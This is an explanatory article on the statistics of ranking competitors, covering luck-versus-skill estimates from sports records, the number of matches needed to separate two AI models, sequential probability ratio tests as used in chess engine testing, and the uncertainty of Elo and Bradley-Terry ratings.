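Every simulated figure depends on win probabilities that the researcher chose. At the same noise level, a league of 128 entrants has a predictive power of 19%, 68% or 85%, depending on how ability is distributed. The Swiss system's advantage over the knock-out is slight with the chess ratings but very large with the least random of the invented probabilities. Ratings from real competitions are more plausible inputs, but they are also estimates from a limited number of matches. Sziklai and colleagues also had to treat chess as a game without draws.

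These simulations also give every entrant a single strength and make each match independent of the others. AI judges can break both assumptions. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes how a judge's preferences can run in a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. No format can recover the true order within a circle, because there isn't one. Guan and Du checked every set of three answers and found such circles in 2% to 11% of them, depending on the judge and the criterion.

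In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4 Turbo judged a round-robin tournament of 20 models, and the resulting ranking disagreed with Chatbot Arena's on about 30 of the 190 pairs. Either ranking could be wrong about those pairs, because the true order of real models is unknown. In a simulation, the programmer sets the true order in advance, so any pair the tournament ranks differently is an error.

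## What sports records show about luck and skill

A sports league's final standings show how much luck went into them, even when the teams' true strengths are unknown. If every match were a coin toss, the teams would still finish with different records, and probability theory gives the size of those differences. Any spread beyond that comes from differences in strength.

### Splitting the spread of results

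The standard deviation is the typical distance of results from their average, and the variance is its square. If luck is unrelated to strength, the variances add:

observed variance = variance of true strength + variance of luck

The chance share is the part of the observed variation that luck accounts for:

chance share = variance of luck / observed variance

The variance due to luck in a team's win rate over n matches is p(1−p)/n, the square of the standard error, where p is the team's chance of winning a match. For a team that wins half its matches, this is 0.25/n. Analysts use 0.25 for every team because p(1−p) is close to that for most teams. For a team that wins 60% of its matches, it is 0.24.

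*Calculating Skill and Luck in Major League Baseball* (Palmer, 2017) checked the formula by simulating 1,000 baseball seasons in which a coin toss decided every game. The standard deviation was 6.35 wins per team, and the formula gives 6.36 for a 162-game season. Palmer also published the real spreads for Major League Baseball (MLB) and the National Football League (NFL), which has a much shorter season.

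| | MLB, 2011–2016 | NFL, 2010–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches per team (n) | 162 | 16 |
| Standard deviation of wins | 10.95 | 3.07 |
| Standard deviation of win rate | 0.0676 | 0.1919 |
| Observed variance of win rate | 0.00457 | 0.03682 |
| Variance of luck (0.25/n) | 0.00154 | 0.01563 |
| Variance of true strength | 0.00303 | 0.02119 |
| Chance share | 34% | 42% |

Luck accounts for more of the variation in win rates in football than in baseball, but only because the football season is a tenth as long. Teams' true win rates have a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points in football and 5.5 in baseball. Luck's share would rise to 84% in baseball if teams played only 16 games, and fall to 7% in football if they played 162.

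At some number of matches, K, luck and strength contribute equally to the spread. K is 0.25 divided by the variance of true strength, which gives about 83 matches in baseball and 12 in football. The chance share after n matches is then

chance share = K / (K + n)

Reducing it to 10% takes nine times K, or about 740 matches per team in baseball and 106 in football.

Economists usually report the same information as the Noll-Scully ratio, which divides the observed standard deviation by the one expected if every game were a coin toss. The chance share is one divided by the square of this ratio. Gordon (2020), in *Competitive Balance in the Free Agent Era*, found an average ratio of 2.36 for baseball from 1901 to 1960 and 1.75 from 1976 to 2020, which correspond to chance shares of roughly 18% and 33%. The share rose mainly because the teams have become more alike.

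The ratio grows with the number of matches, so it can mislead when seasons differ in length. In *Measuring competitive balance in sports* (2021), Doria and Nalebuff showed that it exaggerates imbalance in leagues with long seasons, and they developed measures that don't depend on season length. By these measures, the NFL moves from the most balanced major league to the least balanced, according to *Competitive balance in the UEFA Champions League group stage* (2024).

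### Correcting a record for luck

K also shows how far to trust a single team's record. *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* (2014), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes the baseball analyst Tom Tango's rule of adding K matches to the record, half of them wins. Tango's slightly older data gave a K of 74. A record of 100 wins and 62 losses becomes 137–99, a win rate of 58.1%, or about 94 wins in a full season. A 2–6 start becomes 39–43, so the team's estimated win rate is 47.6% instead of 25%.

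Phil Birnbaum, another baseball analyst, doubted that the same 74 games could work for both an eight-game record and a full season, but he worked through the algebra and found that they do. The rule averages two estimates of a team's strength, its own record and the league average, and gives more weight to the more precise one. The record's precision grows in proportion to n, the number of games played, while the league average's precision stays the same. The right weights are therefore n for the record and a constant K, here 74, for the league average.

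In a second simulation, Palmer gave the teams realistic differences in strength. Teams that won 89 to 91 games had an average true strength of 86.5 wins, and about 70% of them had won more games than their true strength predicted. The 177 real teams that have won 89 to 91 games since 1901 averaged 86.6 wins the following season. Palmer attributes the whole decline to luck, although some of these teams probably became weaker between seasons.

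Even when luck accounts for only a moderate share of the variation across a league, first place can be unreliable because the best teams are often closely matched. When Palmer simulated a single 30-team league over 162 games, luck accounted for about a third of the variation, but the best team finished first 40% of the time. Splitting the league and adding an eight-team playoff reduced that team's chance of winning the title to 22%. In real baseball, the team with the best regular-season record won the championship five times between 1995 and 2016, including once when it was tied for the best record.

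### How often the better team wins

Win rates also depend on the schedule. The NFL gives teams that finished high in the standings some harder opponents the next year, which pushes their win rates toward 50% and makes the league look more even than it is. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2018) avoided this problem in *How Often Does the Best Team Win?* by using betting odds for about 55,500 regular-season matches played in four North American leagues between 2006 and 2016.

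Betting odds give an estimate of each team's chance of winning, while a result shows only who won. In one baseball game, the odds implied a 55.9% chance for the Chicago Cubs and 46.1% for the Arizona Diamondbacks. These add up to 102% because the bookmaker keeps a margin, and dividing both by 1.02 gives 54.8% and 45.2%. In all four leagues, teams won about as often as these adjusted probabilities predicted, so Lopez and his coauthors treated them as the true probabilities.

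They then fitted a state-space model, in which unobserved strengths change over time and the data are noisy measurements of them. For each match, it assumes

ln(p / (1−p)) = home team's strength − visitor's strength + home advantage + random variation

where p is the home team's chance of winning. This extends the Bradley-Terry model by adding home advantage and letting strengths change from week to week and season to season.

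To estimate how often the better team wins, Lopez and colleagues drew two teams at random from the same week and calculated the stronger team's chance of winning on a neutral field. They did this 1,000 times for each league. The table gives the median chance and the standard deviation of team strength converted to rating points. The last column, from Lopez's blog post *Part II*, shows how long a playoff series must be for the better team to win as often as it does in a best-of-seven basketball series.

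| League | Spread of strength | Better team wins one match | Series needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball (NBA) | 115 points | 67% | Best of 7 |
| American football (NFL) | 97 points | 64% | Best of 11 |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 43 points | 57% | Best of 51 |
| Baseball (MLB) | 32 points | 56% | Best of 75 |

In a best-of-seven series between two randomly chosen playoff teams, the better team wins about 80% of the time in basketball but only slightly more than 60% in hockey and baseball. A baseball series would have to be about ten times as long, a best-of-75, to give the better team the same 80% chance. By the best-of-n formula, that chance requires winning about 65% of single matches in a best-of-seven and about 55% in a best-of-75, so the better team's advantage over an even chance in a single match is only about a third as large in baseball as in basketball.

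Lopez and colleagues also simulated seeded playoffs with best-of-seven series in every round. The strongest team won the title about 37% of the time in basketball and football, 19% in hockey and 17% in baseball.

### Upsets by seed

The US men's college basketball tournament is a single-match knock-out with 64 teams in its main bracket. The teams are split into four groups, and a committee seeds each group from 1 to 16. BracketOdds' *seed records*, a University of Illinois web page, covers 41 tournaments from 1985 to 2026. Each first-round pairing of seeds has occurred 164 times, for a total of 1,312 matches.

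| Seeds | Higher seed's wins and losses | Upset rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 v 16 | 162–2 | 1.2% |
| 2 v 15 | 153–11 | 6.7% |
| 3 v 14 | 141–23 | 14.0% |
| 4 v 13 | 131–33 | 20.1% |
| 5 v 12 | 106–58 | 35.4% |
| 6 v 11 | 100–64 | 39.0% |
| 7 v 10 | 101–63 | 38.4% |
| 8 v 9 | 77–87 | 53.0% |

Even after four decades, these rates are imprecise. The standard error for fifth seeds against twelfth seeds is 3.7 percentage points. The ninth seeds' win rate against eighth seeds is less than one standard error above 50%, so it isn't good evidence that the committee ranks them in the wrong order.

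Top seeds won all 104 of their first-round matches through 2010, but have since lost two of 60. BracketOdds marks this decline as statistically significant at the 1% level, along with declines for second and sixth seeds. However, if two upsets fell at random among the top seeds' 164 matches, both would land in the last 60 about 13% of the time. None of the three declines reaches the 1% level in a standard two-sided test that allows for luck in both periods. They reach it only if one treats the rates before 2011 as exact, though those also come from a limited number of matches.

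### Why an upset rate does not measure luck

All the matches in this tournament have the same rules and length, but the upset rate ranges from 1% to 53%, mostly because some opponents are more evenly matched than others. Top seeds beat sixteenth seeds almost every time but won only 27 of 51 matches against second seeds in the round of eight.

An upset becomes more likely when the opponents are closer in strength or when the match is more random, and the upset rate alone doesn't show which is the cause. In the simulations by Ryvkin and Ortmann, the chance of an upset depends only on the gap in ability divided by the noise level. A gap of 1 with a noise level of 2 gives a 36% chance, and so does a gap of 0.5 with a noise level of 1.

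In *Parity and Predictability of Competitions*, Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner counted upsets in more than 300,000 matches over about a century. They defined an upset as a win by the team with the worse record at the time, and counted a tie as half an upset. The upset rate was 45.2% in English soccer, 44.1% in baseball, 41.4% in hockey, 36.5% in basketball and 36.4% in American football. Excluding matches between teams with similar records changed these rates by less than half a percentage point on average.

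Ben-Naim and his coauthors use the rate to measure how competitive a league is, which suits it better than measuring luck. They found that football had become much more competitive over the previous 40 years, and credited revenue sharing, the player draft and harder schedules for strong teams. Revenue sharing and the draft make teams more equal, but they don't make a match between two given teams more random.

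The chance share has the same limitation. Gilbert and Wells (2018), in *Ludometrics*, argue that the amount of luck in a game always depends on who plays it. They define luck as

luck = 1 − I/H

where H is the uncertainty about a player's result before anyone knows who the player is, and I is the average reduction in that uncertainty once the player's identity is known, with opponents drawn at random. If all the players are equally good, knowing who is playing doesn't help predict the result, so the game counts as pure luck. Comparing the luck in two games therefore requires groups of players with a similar range of expertise.

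Random opponents matter because many online games match players of similar skill, so nearly everyone wins about half the time. An expert would still easily beat a beginner, so these games aren't pure luck. Gilbert and Wells use a statistical model to estimate the results of such mismatches even when they rarely occur.

### What carries over to AI models

The variance calculation for teams also works for AI models, with two adjustments. The first is to use the model's own win rate for p. If a model wins 90% of its matches, p(1−p) is 0.09, so using 0.25, the value for even matches, would greatly overstate the role of luck. The second is to account for ties, which reduce the luck variance when each counts as half a win, by a quarter if two equal models tie a quarter of their matches.

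The chance share also falls when a leaderboard covers a wider range of models. Suppose ten models each play 400 matches against the same reference opponents, and their true win rates average 50% with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The standard deviation due to luck is 2.5 points, so the chance share is 61%. Adding ten models whose true win rates have the same spread but average 30% lowers the chance share for all 20 to about 5%, but the order of the original ten is as uncertain as before.

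Other features of sport don't carry over to AI models. A basketball team playing at home has a 62% chance of beating an equal opponent, which is equivalent to a lead of 85 rating points. AI models have no home advantage, and when they play chess, organizers can cancel the comparable advantage of playing white by having them alternate colors. Injuries and the resting of top players before the playoffs also affect sports results but not matches between AI models.

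A bigger difference between sports teams and AI models is that a team's strength keeps changing. In the state-space model, a basketball team's strength typically shifts by about 29 rating points from one week to the next, and a baseball team's by about five. Between seasons, strengths also move 31% to 46% of the way back toward the average, depending on the league. A team can therefore change before it has played enough matches for a precise estimate of its strength. An AI model's old results remain useful until its developer changes the model, so new results keep improving the estimate.

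## How many matches it takes to tell two models apart

The number of matches needed to show which of two models is stronger depends mainly on the gap between them, and also on how often the tester will accept a wrong answer.

### The sample size for one pair

A test can find a difference between two equally strong models, or it can miss a real one. The significance level limits the first error. At 5% two-sided significance, a test finds a difference between equally strong models 5% of the time, with each model ahead in half of those cases. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference. Testers commonly aim for 80%, which means missing one real difference in five. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes 80% as often taken to be the minimum.

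Suppose the models play n matches without ties. If they are equal, the standard error of the observed win share is 0.5/√n, and the share lands within 1.96 standard errors of 50% in 95% of tests. The tester therefore declares a winner only when the share is further from 50% than that. If the stronger model's true win share is p, the observed share varies around p instead, with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). It exceeds a threshold 80% of the time when p is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, so

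p − 0.5 = 1.96 × 0.5/√n + 0.84 × √(p(1−p))/√n

Solving for n gives

n = (0.98 + 0.84√(p(1−p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

For a 100-point lead, the Elo formula gives a p of 0.640, so n is 98. In 98 matches, 59 wins are enough to declare a winner, and the stronger model wins 63 on average. The table also gives the numbers for 90% power, calculated with 1.28 in place of 0.84.

| Lead in rating points | Expected share of wins | Decisive matches, 80% power | Decisive matches, 90% power |
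|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 98 | 130 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 | 510 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,370 | 3,170 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,480 | 12,700 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 37,900 | 50,700 |

For 80% power, a simple rule reproduces the table closely:

matches ≈ 950,000 / (lead in rating points)²

Halving the lead quadruples the number of matches needed to confirm it, because the standard error must also halve, and it falls only with the square root of the number of matches. Confirming Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon would take about 19,300 decisive votes from matches between the two models alone.

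The same formula gives the smallest difference that a fixed number of matches can reliably detect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating this difference when the number of test questions is fixed, then deciding whether the test is worth running. For n decisive head-to-head matches, it is about 970/√n rating points, so a thousand matches can detect a lead of 31 points. Forty matches, the minimum per pair in Google's chess league, can detect only leads of about 160 points or more, even if none is a draw.

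A test with too few matches can miss a real difference between two models, exaggerate it, or favor the weaker model. Suppose two models 20 points apart play 100 matches. The result will be statistically significant only about 10% of the time, and about one in 15 of those significant results will favor the weaker model. A significant result also requires one model to win at least 60 matches, which corresponds to a lead of 70 points or more, at least three times the true gap.

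### What ties do to the count

The table counts decisive matches only. If a third of all matches end in ties, 380 decisive matches take about 570 in total.

That calculation measures the 50-point lead in decisive matches alone. Counting each tie as half a win moves both models' win rates toward 50%, so the same pair would appear only 33 points apart. If the lead is 50 points with ties included, the stronger model must win 61% of the decisive matches, and about 250 matches in total are enough to tell the two apart. Ties can therefore raise or lower the number of matches needed, depending on how the rating counts them.

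The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, give the example of an engine that wins 19 games, loses two and draws 79. Its score of 58.5% corresponds to a lead of only 60 rating points, but the result is convincing because two equal engines would split 21 decisive games this unevenly only about once in 4,500 attempts. In 100 games without draws, 58 or 59 wins would not be statistically significant.

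The same reasoning applies to benchmark questions with right and wrong answers. The standard method, McNemar's test, uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* explains.

An early arena comparison shows how easily an analyst can miscount. Arvan's *Challenges in Evaluating LLMs* examined 321 votes between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-v1, then first and second on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 won 37%, Claude-v1 won 30%, and 33% were ties. Arvan gave each model a score for every vote and compared the two sets of scores with a t-test, a standard test for a difference between averages. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equal, was 0.0265, below the 0.05 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

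However, that test treats the two sets of scores as independent, even though each vote for GPT-4 is a vote against Claude-v1. Counting each vote once raises the p-value to about 0.12, which isn't significant. Confirming a lead of this size, about 24 rating points, would take roughly 1,100 votes.

### Playing both sides

In chess, testers can remove much of the luck of colors and openings by having the two models play each opening twice, once with each color, and scoring the two games as a pair.

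Suppose white wins 80% of games from a certain opening when the players are equal. If the tester assigns colors at random, each model has a 50% chance of winning each game, and the variance per game is 0.25. If the models instead play the opening once, then swap colors and play it again, white's advantage cancels out and the variance per game falls to 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The paired test therefore needs 36% fewer games to detect the same difference in score.

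The tester must also analyze the games in pairs, because a standard error calculated from single games still includes luck that the design has removed. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes a model with five possible outcomes for each pair, from two losses to two wins, and reports that it saves a substantial amount of testing. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) reproduces a test of 89,472 games in which the variance calculated from pairs is 49% lower than that calculated from single games.

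Stockfish's developers use openings that favor one side, because strong engines draw nearly every game from a balanced position. With more balanced openings, pairing reduces variance less. Laskos (2019) measured reductions of only 9% and 12% in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*. In the same discussion, Michel pointed out that two nearly identical engines may play the return game much like the first. That reduces the luck but also pulls the score toward 50%, so the tester gains only if the luck shrinks by more than the score's distance from 50%.

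Each preference vote already compares the two models on the same prompt. With an AI judge, showing the two answers in both orders cancels any preference for the first answer, like swapping colors in chess.

Pairing helps even more on benchmarks. Suppose one model answers 72% of questions correctly and another 70%. If each answered its own random set of questions, the tester would need about 8,080 questions per model for 80% power. If both answer the same questions, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of the questions, about 2,940 are enough.

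*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) checked a sample-size formula of this kind by simulation and found that the actual power was between 79.6% and 82.7%. It also compared five small open models on four benchmarks. In seven of the 40 comparisons, the models' scores were within two percentage points of each other. In six of these, the difference was not significant under any of four tests. In the seventh, one test gave a p-value of 0.049 and another gave 0.054, so whether the difference counted as significant depended on the test. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) combines pairing with a correction for comparing many models at once.

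### Stopping when the result looks good

The 5% error rate applies when the tester chooses the number of matches beforehand and checks the result once. If the tester checks repeatedly and stops at the first significant result, each check is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference.

If two models are equal and a tester checks the results at two evenly spaced points, the chance of wrongly declaring a winner is 8.3%. It rises to 14% with five checks and 19% with ten. A tester who adds matches only after a disappointing result has the same problem, because a lucky result at the first check would have ended the test.

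*Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) points out that if a tester checks after every match and never gives up, an ordinary test will eventually declare a winner between two equal models. Collecting more data does not prevent this, because the lead measured in standard errors keeps fluctuating however many matches the models play, and eventually passes 1.96.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which people chose at random between two political candidates. It tested whether the candidate's region affected the choice after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. About 35% of the simulations found a false effect at least once. Leaderboards offer even more opportunities for error because they compare many models. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked their rank intervals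 200 times. Depending on the method, 30% to 51% of runs produced at least one false statement about the ranking.

### The sequential probability ratio test

A tester can check the results after every match and still control the error rate by using a stricter stopping rule. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known rule, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), in the 1940s.

The tester first chooses two hypotheses about model A's lead over model B, for example that the two are equal and that A is 50 points stronger. A's chance of winning a match is 50% under the first hypothesis and 57.1% under the second.

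After each match, the tester compares how probable the result was under the two hypotheses. A win for A is 57.1/50, or 1.143, times as probable if A is stronger. A loss is 42.9/50, or 0.857, times as probable. Multiplying these ratios over all the matches shows how strongly the results favor one hypothesis over the other. Testers usually add the natural logarithms of the ratios instead. The total, called the log-likelihood ratio, starts at zero, rises by 0.134 with each win and falls by 0.154 with each loss.

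The tester stops when the total reaches an upper or a lower limit. Debian's *SPRT.cpp*, a file of engine-testing code, calculates them as

upper limit = ln((1−β)/α), lower limit = ln(β/(1−α))

where α is the chance of accepting the second hypothesis when the first is true, and β is the chance of the opposite error. If both are 5%, the upper limit is ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94, and the lower limit is −2.94. At the upper limit, the tester concludes that A is stronger. At the lower limit, the tester rejects the claim of a 50-point lead.

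After 60 wins and 40 losses, for example, the total is 60 × 0.134 − 40 × 0.154, or about 1.85 using unrounded values. This result would be just significant in a single test after 100 matches, but the SPRT continues because the total is still below the upper limit. A could reach that limit in as few as 23 matches by winning them all.

These limits control the errors because every sequence of results that ends at the upper limit is at least 19 times as probable if A is 50 points stronger as it is if the models are equal. So if the test reaches that limit 95% of the time when A is 50 points stronger, it reaches the limit at most 5% of the time when the models are equal. The 5% bound applies to the whole test, however many times the tester checks the results.

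The test takes about 260 matches on average if either hypothesis is true. A test with a fixed number of matches and the same error rates takes 524. If A's true lead is 25 points, halfway between the hypotheses, the average rises to somewhat over 400, and an individual test can run much longer. A pass doesn't prove that the lead is 50 points, since a model with a 25-point lead passes half the time.

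Other methods let a tester check the results continually without a specific second hypothesis. Khosravi and Huo imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that one model will outscore another. If that model is not better, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The tester can therefore declare that model the winner once the gambler has 20 units.

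A method with this guarantee can detect fewer differences from the same data. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* applied such a method to a survey of 18,021 people about asylum seekers and, by the end of the survey, detected 20 of 27 possible effects, compared with 24 for the ordinary method. The method saves data when a difference is larger than the researchers planned for. In simulations, they could stop after less than 80% of the planned sample on average when the effect was 25% larger than planned, and after about 35% when it was twice as large. The savings can be very small when models are close. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that such models may need nearly the full set of questions.

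### How chess programmers use it

Nearly all the leading chess engines rely on the SPRT, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. Stockfish's developers run it on Fishtest, a public system that uses volunteers' computers to play the games. A new version first plays the current one in fast games, with 10 seconds per side plus 0.1 seconds per move. If it passes, it goes through a second test with 60 seconds per side plus 0.6 seconds per move.

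| Type of test | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| New idea, fast games | 0 | 2 |
| New idea, slower games | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Simpler code | −1.75 | 0.25 |

These numbers are in normalized Elo, which divides the gain in score by the random variation per game, so the expected length of a test depends only on the hypotheses, not on how many games end in draws. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) lists the same result as −1.50 ordinary rating points and −2.95 normalized points. Two normalized points are therefore about one ordinary point in fast games.

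Detecting gains this small takes many games. A change worth two normalized points passes the first test 95% of the time, and the test takes about 160,000 games on average. A change worth one point passes half the time and takes about 260,000 games, while one worth four almost always passes and takes about 60,000. Developers of weaker engines can find larger improvements, so Chess Programming Wiki suggests hypotheses of 0 and 10 for most of those engines. Making the gap between the hypotheses five times as wide reduces the number of games needed to about a twenty-fifth.

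Real tests show the same range. In Next Chess Move's records, new settings passed quickly (*Dev Builds » 20260218-0454*, 2026), the removal of a memory rule took much longer (*Dev Builds » 20251221-1443*, 2025), and a speedup took nearly half a million games (*Dev Builds » 20260810-1301*, 2026). The table gives the gains implied by the wins and losses in each test.

| Change | Games in each test | Gain in rating points |
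|---|---|---|
| New settings, February 2026 | 21,424 and 33,410 | 4.1 and 3.0 |
| New settings, May 2026 | 78,172 and 44,360 | 1.4 and 2.4 |
| Skipping weak lines sooner, February 2026 | 89,472 and 95,880 | 1.5 and 1.6 |
| Removing a memory rule, December 2025 | 107,006 and 263,190 | 1.1 and 0.9 |
| Speedup, August 2026 | 480,448 | 0.7 |

Stockfish's developers also guard against misuse of the test. *Creating my first test* tells them never to stop a standard test by hand, except to fix a critical bug early on. *Fishtest faq* limits them to four or five attempts at one idea, because each extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Each version of a worthless change has a 5% chance of passing the first test, so at least one of five versions passes 23% of the time. The second test stops most of these, and a single worthless version passes both tests only about once in 1,700 attempts.

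The measured gains of accepted changes are still too high on average, because a change is more likely to pass when chance has raised its score. When the developers later test many changes together against an older release, the total gain is usually less than the sum of the individual estimates.

### When a clear gap is too small to matter

A gain of 1.5 rating points raises an engine's expected score from 50% to 50.2%. No chess player would notice it, but Stockfish's developers can accumulate such gains. Stockfish 19 was up to 44 points stronger than Stockfish 18, enough to score 56% against it.

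A small lead makes little difference to someone choosing a chatbot. With a 5-point lead, the stronger model wins about 507 of every 1,000 decisive comparisons. A user who ran 100 such comparisons would find the stronger model ahead only 56% of the time, counting an even split as half. A difference in price or speed could easily matter more. Arvan similarly argues that a marginal improvement may not justify replacing a model already in use.

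Statistical significance doesn't show whether a lead is large enough to matter, because with enough matches even the smallest lead becomes significant. The user has to decide beforehand how large a lead would justify switching models, then compare the whole 95% interval with that figure. Suppose the user would switch for a 10-point lead, and 10,000 matches show a lead of 9 points. The interval runs from about 2 to 16 points, so the leader is almost certainly stronger, but its lead could be either too small to matter or large enough to justify switching.

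Showing that two models are practically the same also takes many matches. If they are exactly equal, about 12,700 decisive matches give an 80% chance that the entire confidence interval for their rating difference lies within 10 points of zero. Finding no significant difference after 100 matches is much weaker evidence that the models are practically the same.

Stockfish's developers apply a similar standard to their own code. They may reject a change that passes both tests, and a complicated change must bring a significant benefit. A change that simplifies the code faces an easier test, in which it only has to avoid making the engine noticeably weaker.

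A gap can also depend on the test conditions. The new settings of February 2026 gained three to four points in very slow games but lost about six in fast ones. Similarly, a model's lead on slow, difficult tasks may not hold for a user who needs quick answers.

A much shorter test is enough for someone who has to pick one of two models and doesn't mind which they get if the models are less than 50 points apart. They can run matches until one model is 11 wins ahead and choose that one. If the true lead is 50 points, this takes 71 decisive matches on average and picks the stronger model 96% of the time. If the models are equal, it takes 121 decisive matches on average.

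## How uncertain the order is when many models are rated together

A tester can compare two models using only the matches between them, but an arena rates hundreds of models from one pool of results, so the error in each model's rating depends partly on the errors in its opponents' ratings. The running Elo method that Chatbot Arena used at first also adds an error that more matches don't remove.

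### Ratings that keep moving

The running method changes both players' ratings after every match:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected share of wins)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that the organizer chooses. If K is 32 and the players have equal ratings, a win moves 16 points from the loser to the winner. If the winner was 200 points ahead, only 8 points move.

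Suppose a model's strength never changes and it always plays equally strong opponents whose ratings are correct and fixed. Each match moves its rating up or down by about K/2, which adds K²/4 to the variance. The updates also pull the rating toward its true value. When the rating is too high, the predicted win rate is too high as well, so a loss lowers the rating by more than a win raises it. On average, this removes a fraction K/695 of the error per match, and so about 2K/695 of the variance. The two effects balance when the variance is 695K/8, or about 87 × K. The rating's standard deviation therefore settles at about √(87 × K), and playing more matches doesn't reduce it.

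| K | Typical error, in rating points | Matches to remove 95% of an initial error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 520 |
| 16 | 37 | 130 |
| 32 | 53 | 65 |

A small K gives steadier ratings, but a new model takes longer to reach its proper place. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) tested the same formula by simulating a league of 30 players. With an average K of 20, the predicted and simulated standard deviations were both 42 points. With a K of 60, the predicted value was 72 points and the simulated value was 76.

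The gap between two such ratings includes the errors in both. Szczecinski calculates that the higher-rated player has about an 84% chance of being stronger when the gap is √(174K) points. That is 53 points at K = 16 and 42 points at K = 10, which is about the lowest value used in chess. In March 2026, neighbors among the world's top 20 chess players were less than 20 points apart, so their ratings can't establish their order with much confidence.

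Noise also makes gaps between ratings look larger than they are. In the simulated league with K = 60, predictions were most accurate when Szczecinski divided each gap by 1.45, so a 100-point lead counted as only about 69 points. Before the ratings have moved far enough from their starting values, gaps look too small instead. Six years of FIFA's men's football rankings showed this pattern for the vast majority of national teams.

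Cortez and Tossounian (2024), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, prove that the ratings of unchanging players keep fluctuating, but their distribution converges to a fixed one. As K approaches zero, the average error shrinks at least as fast as the square root of K. Their simulations also show a slight bias in the ratings, which arises because the win curve flattens as the lead grows. For a model 200 points stronger than its opponents, the bias at K = 32 is about 4 points upward, which is small compared with a typical error of 53 points.

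Less is known about players whose strength changes. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) lists proving how closely ratings follow those changes as an open problem.

### Why the order of the matches matters

Suppose two models start with equal ratings and play 20 matches at K = 32. Model A wins the first ten and model B wins the last ten, so the score is tied at 10–10. A leads by 221 points after ten matches, but B finishes 130 points ahead. If B had won the first ten and A the last ten, A would have finished 130 points ahead with the same tied score.

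An analyst can reduce this effect by shuffling the matches many times and averaging the ratings. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) tried this with a strong, a middling and a weak model. With the matches in a single order, the strong model led the middling one by 149 points at K = 1 and by 270 at K = 16. Averaged over 100 shuffled orders, the leads were 118 and 178 points. The choice of K therefore still made a 60-point difference after shuffling, probably in part because at K = 1 a rating needs about 2,100 matches to lose 95% of its initial error. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) used up to 1,000 shuffles and still found unstable ranks for some language models.

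At first, LMSYS also averaged Chatbot Arena's ratings over 1,000 shuffles. The averages were stable, but the intervals from the same shuffles were too wide because they included the noise of each run. The switch to a Bradley-Terry fit in December 2023 left the ratings and their order almost unchanged, so its main benefit was more accurate error margins. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes the running score's failure to converge as both a benefit and a drawback, because the score can adapt when the models or voters change but never settles on the true ratings when they stay the same.

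### Fitting all the results at once

The likelihood is the probability that a given set of ratings assigns to all the results that occurred. Computers work with its logarithm, which turns a product over all matches into a sum:

ln L = Σ w_ij × ln(p_ij)

Here w_ij is the number of times model i beat model j, counting ties as half-wins, and p_ij is the chance that i beats j according to the ratings. The sum includes each pair twice, once for each possible winner. The Bradley-Terry fit is the set of ratings that makes this sum largest.

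At that maximum, every model's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 matches, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A and C split their 100 matches evenly. The fit places A 23 points above B, and B 23 points above C. It predicts that A wins 53.3 matches against B and 56.7 against C. These predictions differ from A's actual 60 and 50 wins, but both pairs of numbers add up to 110.

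Szczecinski shows that each update in the running Elo method is a small step toward a higher likelihood, based on a single match. The steps never get smaller, so the ratings keep moving around the maximum instead of settling there.

A model that has won all its matches has no best-fitting rating, because raising its rating always makes the results more probable. Angelopoulos and colleagues include an optional penalty for large ratings, which keeps the ratings finite and unique when there are few votes.

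### The standard error of a rating

If the opponents' ratings are known, the standard error of a model's fitted rating is

standard error = 174 / √(sum of p(1−p) over its matches)

where p is the model's chance of winning each match. Against even opponents, p(1−p) is 0.25, so the standard error after N matches is 347/√N. A lopsided match is less informative because its result is easier to predict. The table gives the 95% margins on either side of the rating.

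| Matches | Even opponents | Opponents 200 points away | Opponents 400 points away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±21.5 | ±25.2 | ±37.5 |
| 10,000 | ±6.8 | ±8.0 | ±11.8 |
| 30,000 | ±3.9 | ±4.6 | ±6.8 |

This formula assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the matches correctly and that no match ends in a tie. Two other methods rely less on these assumptions. One is the bootstrap, which draws votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original set, and then fits the ratings again. After many repetitions, the spread of the fitted ratings shows how much they would vary if the arena collected a new set of votes.

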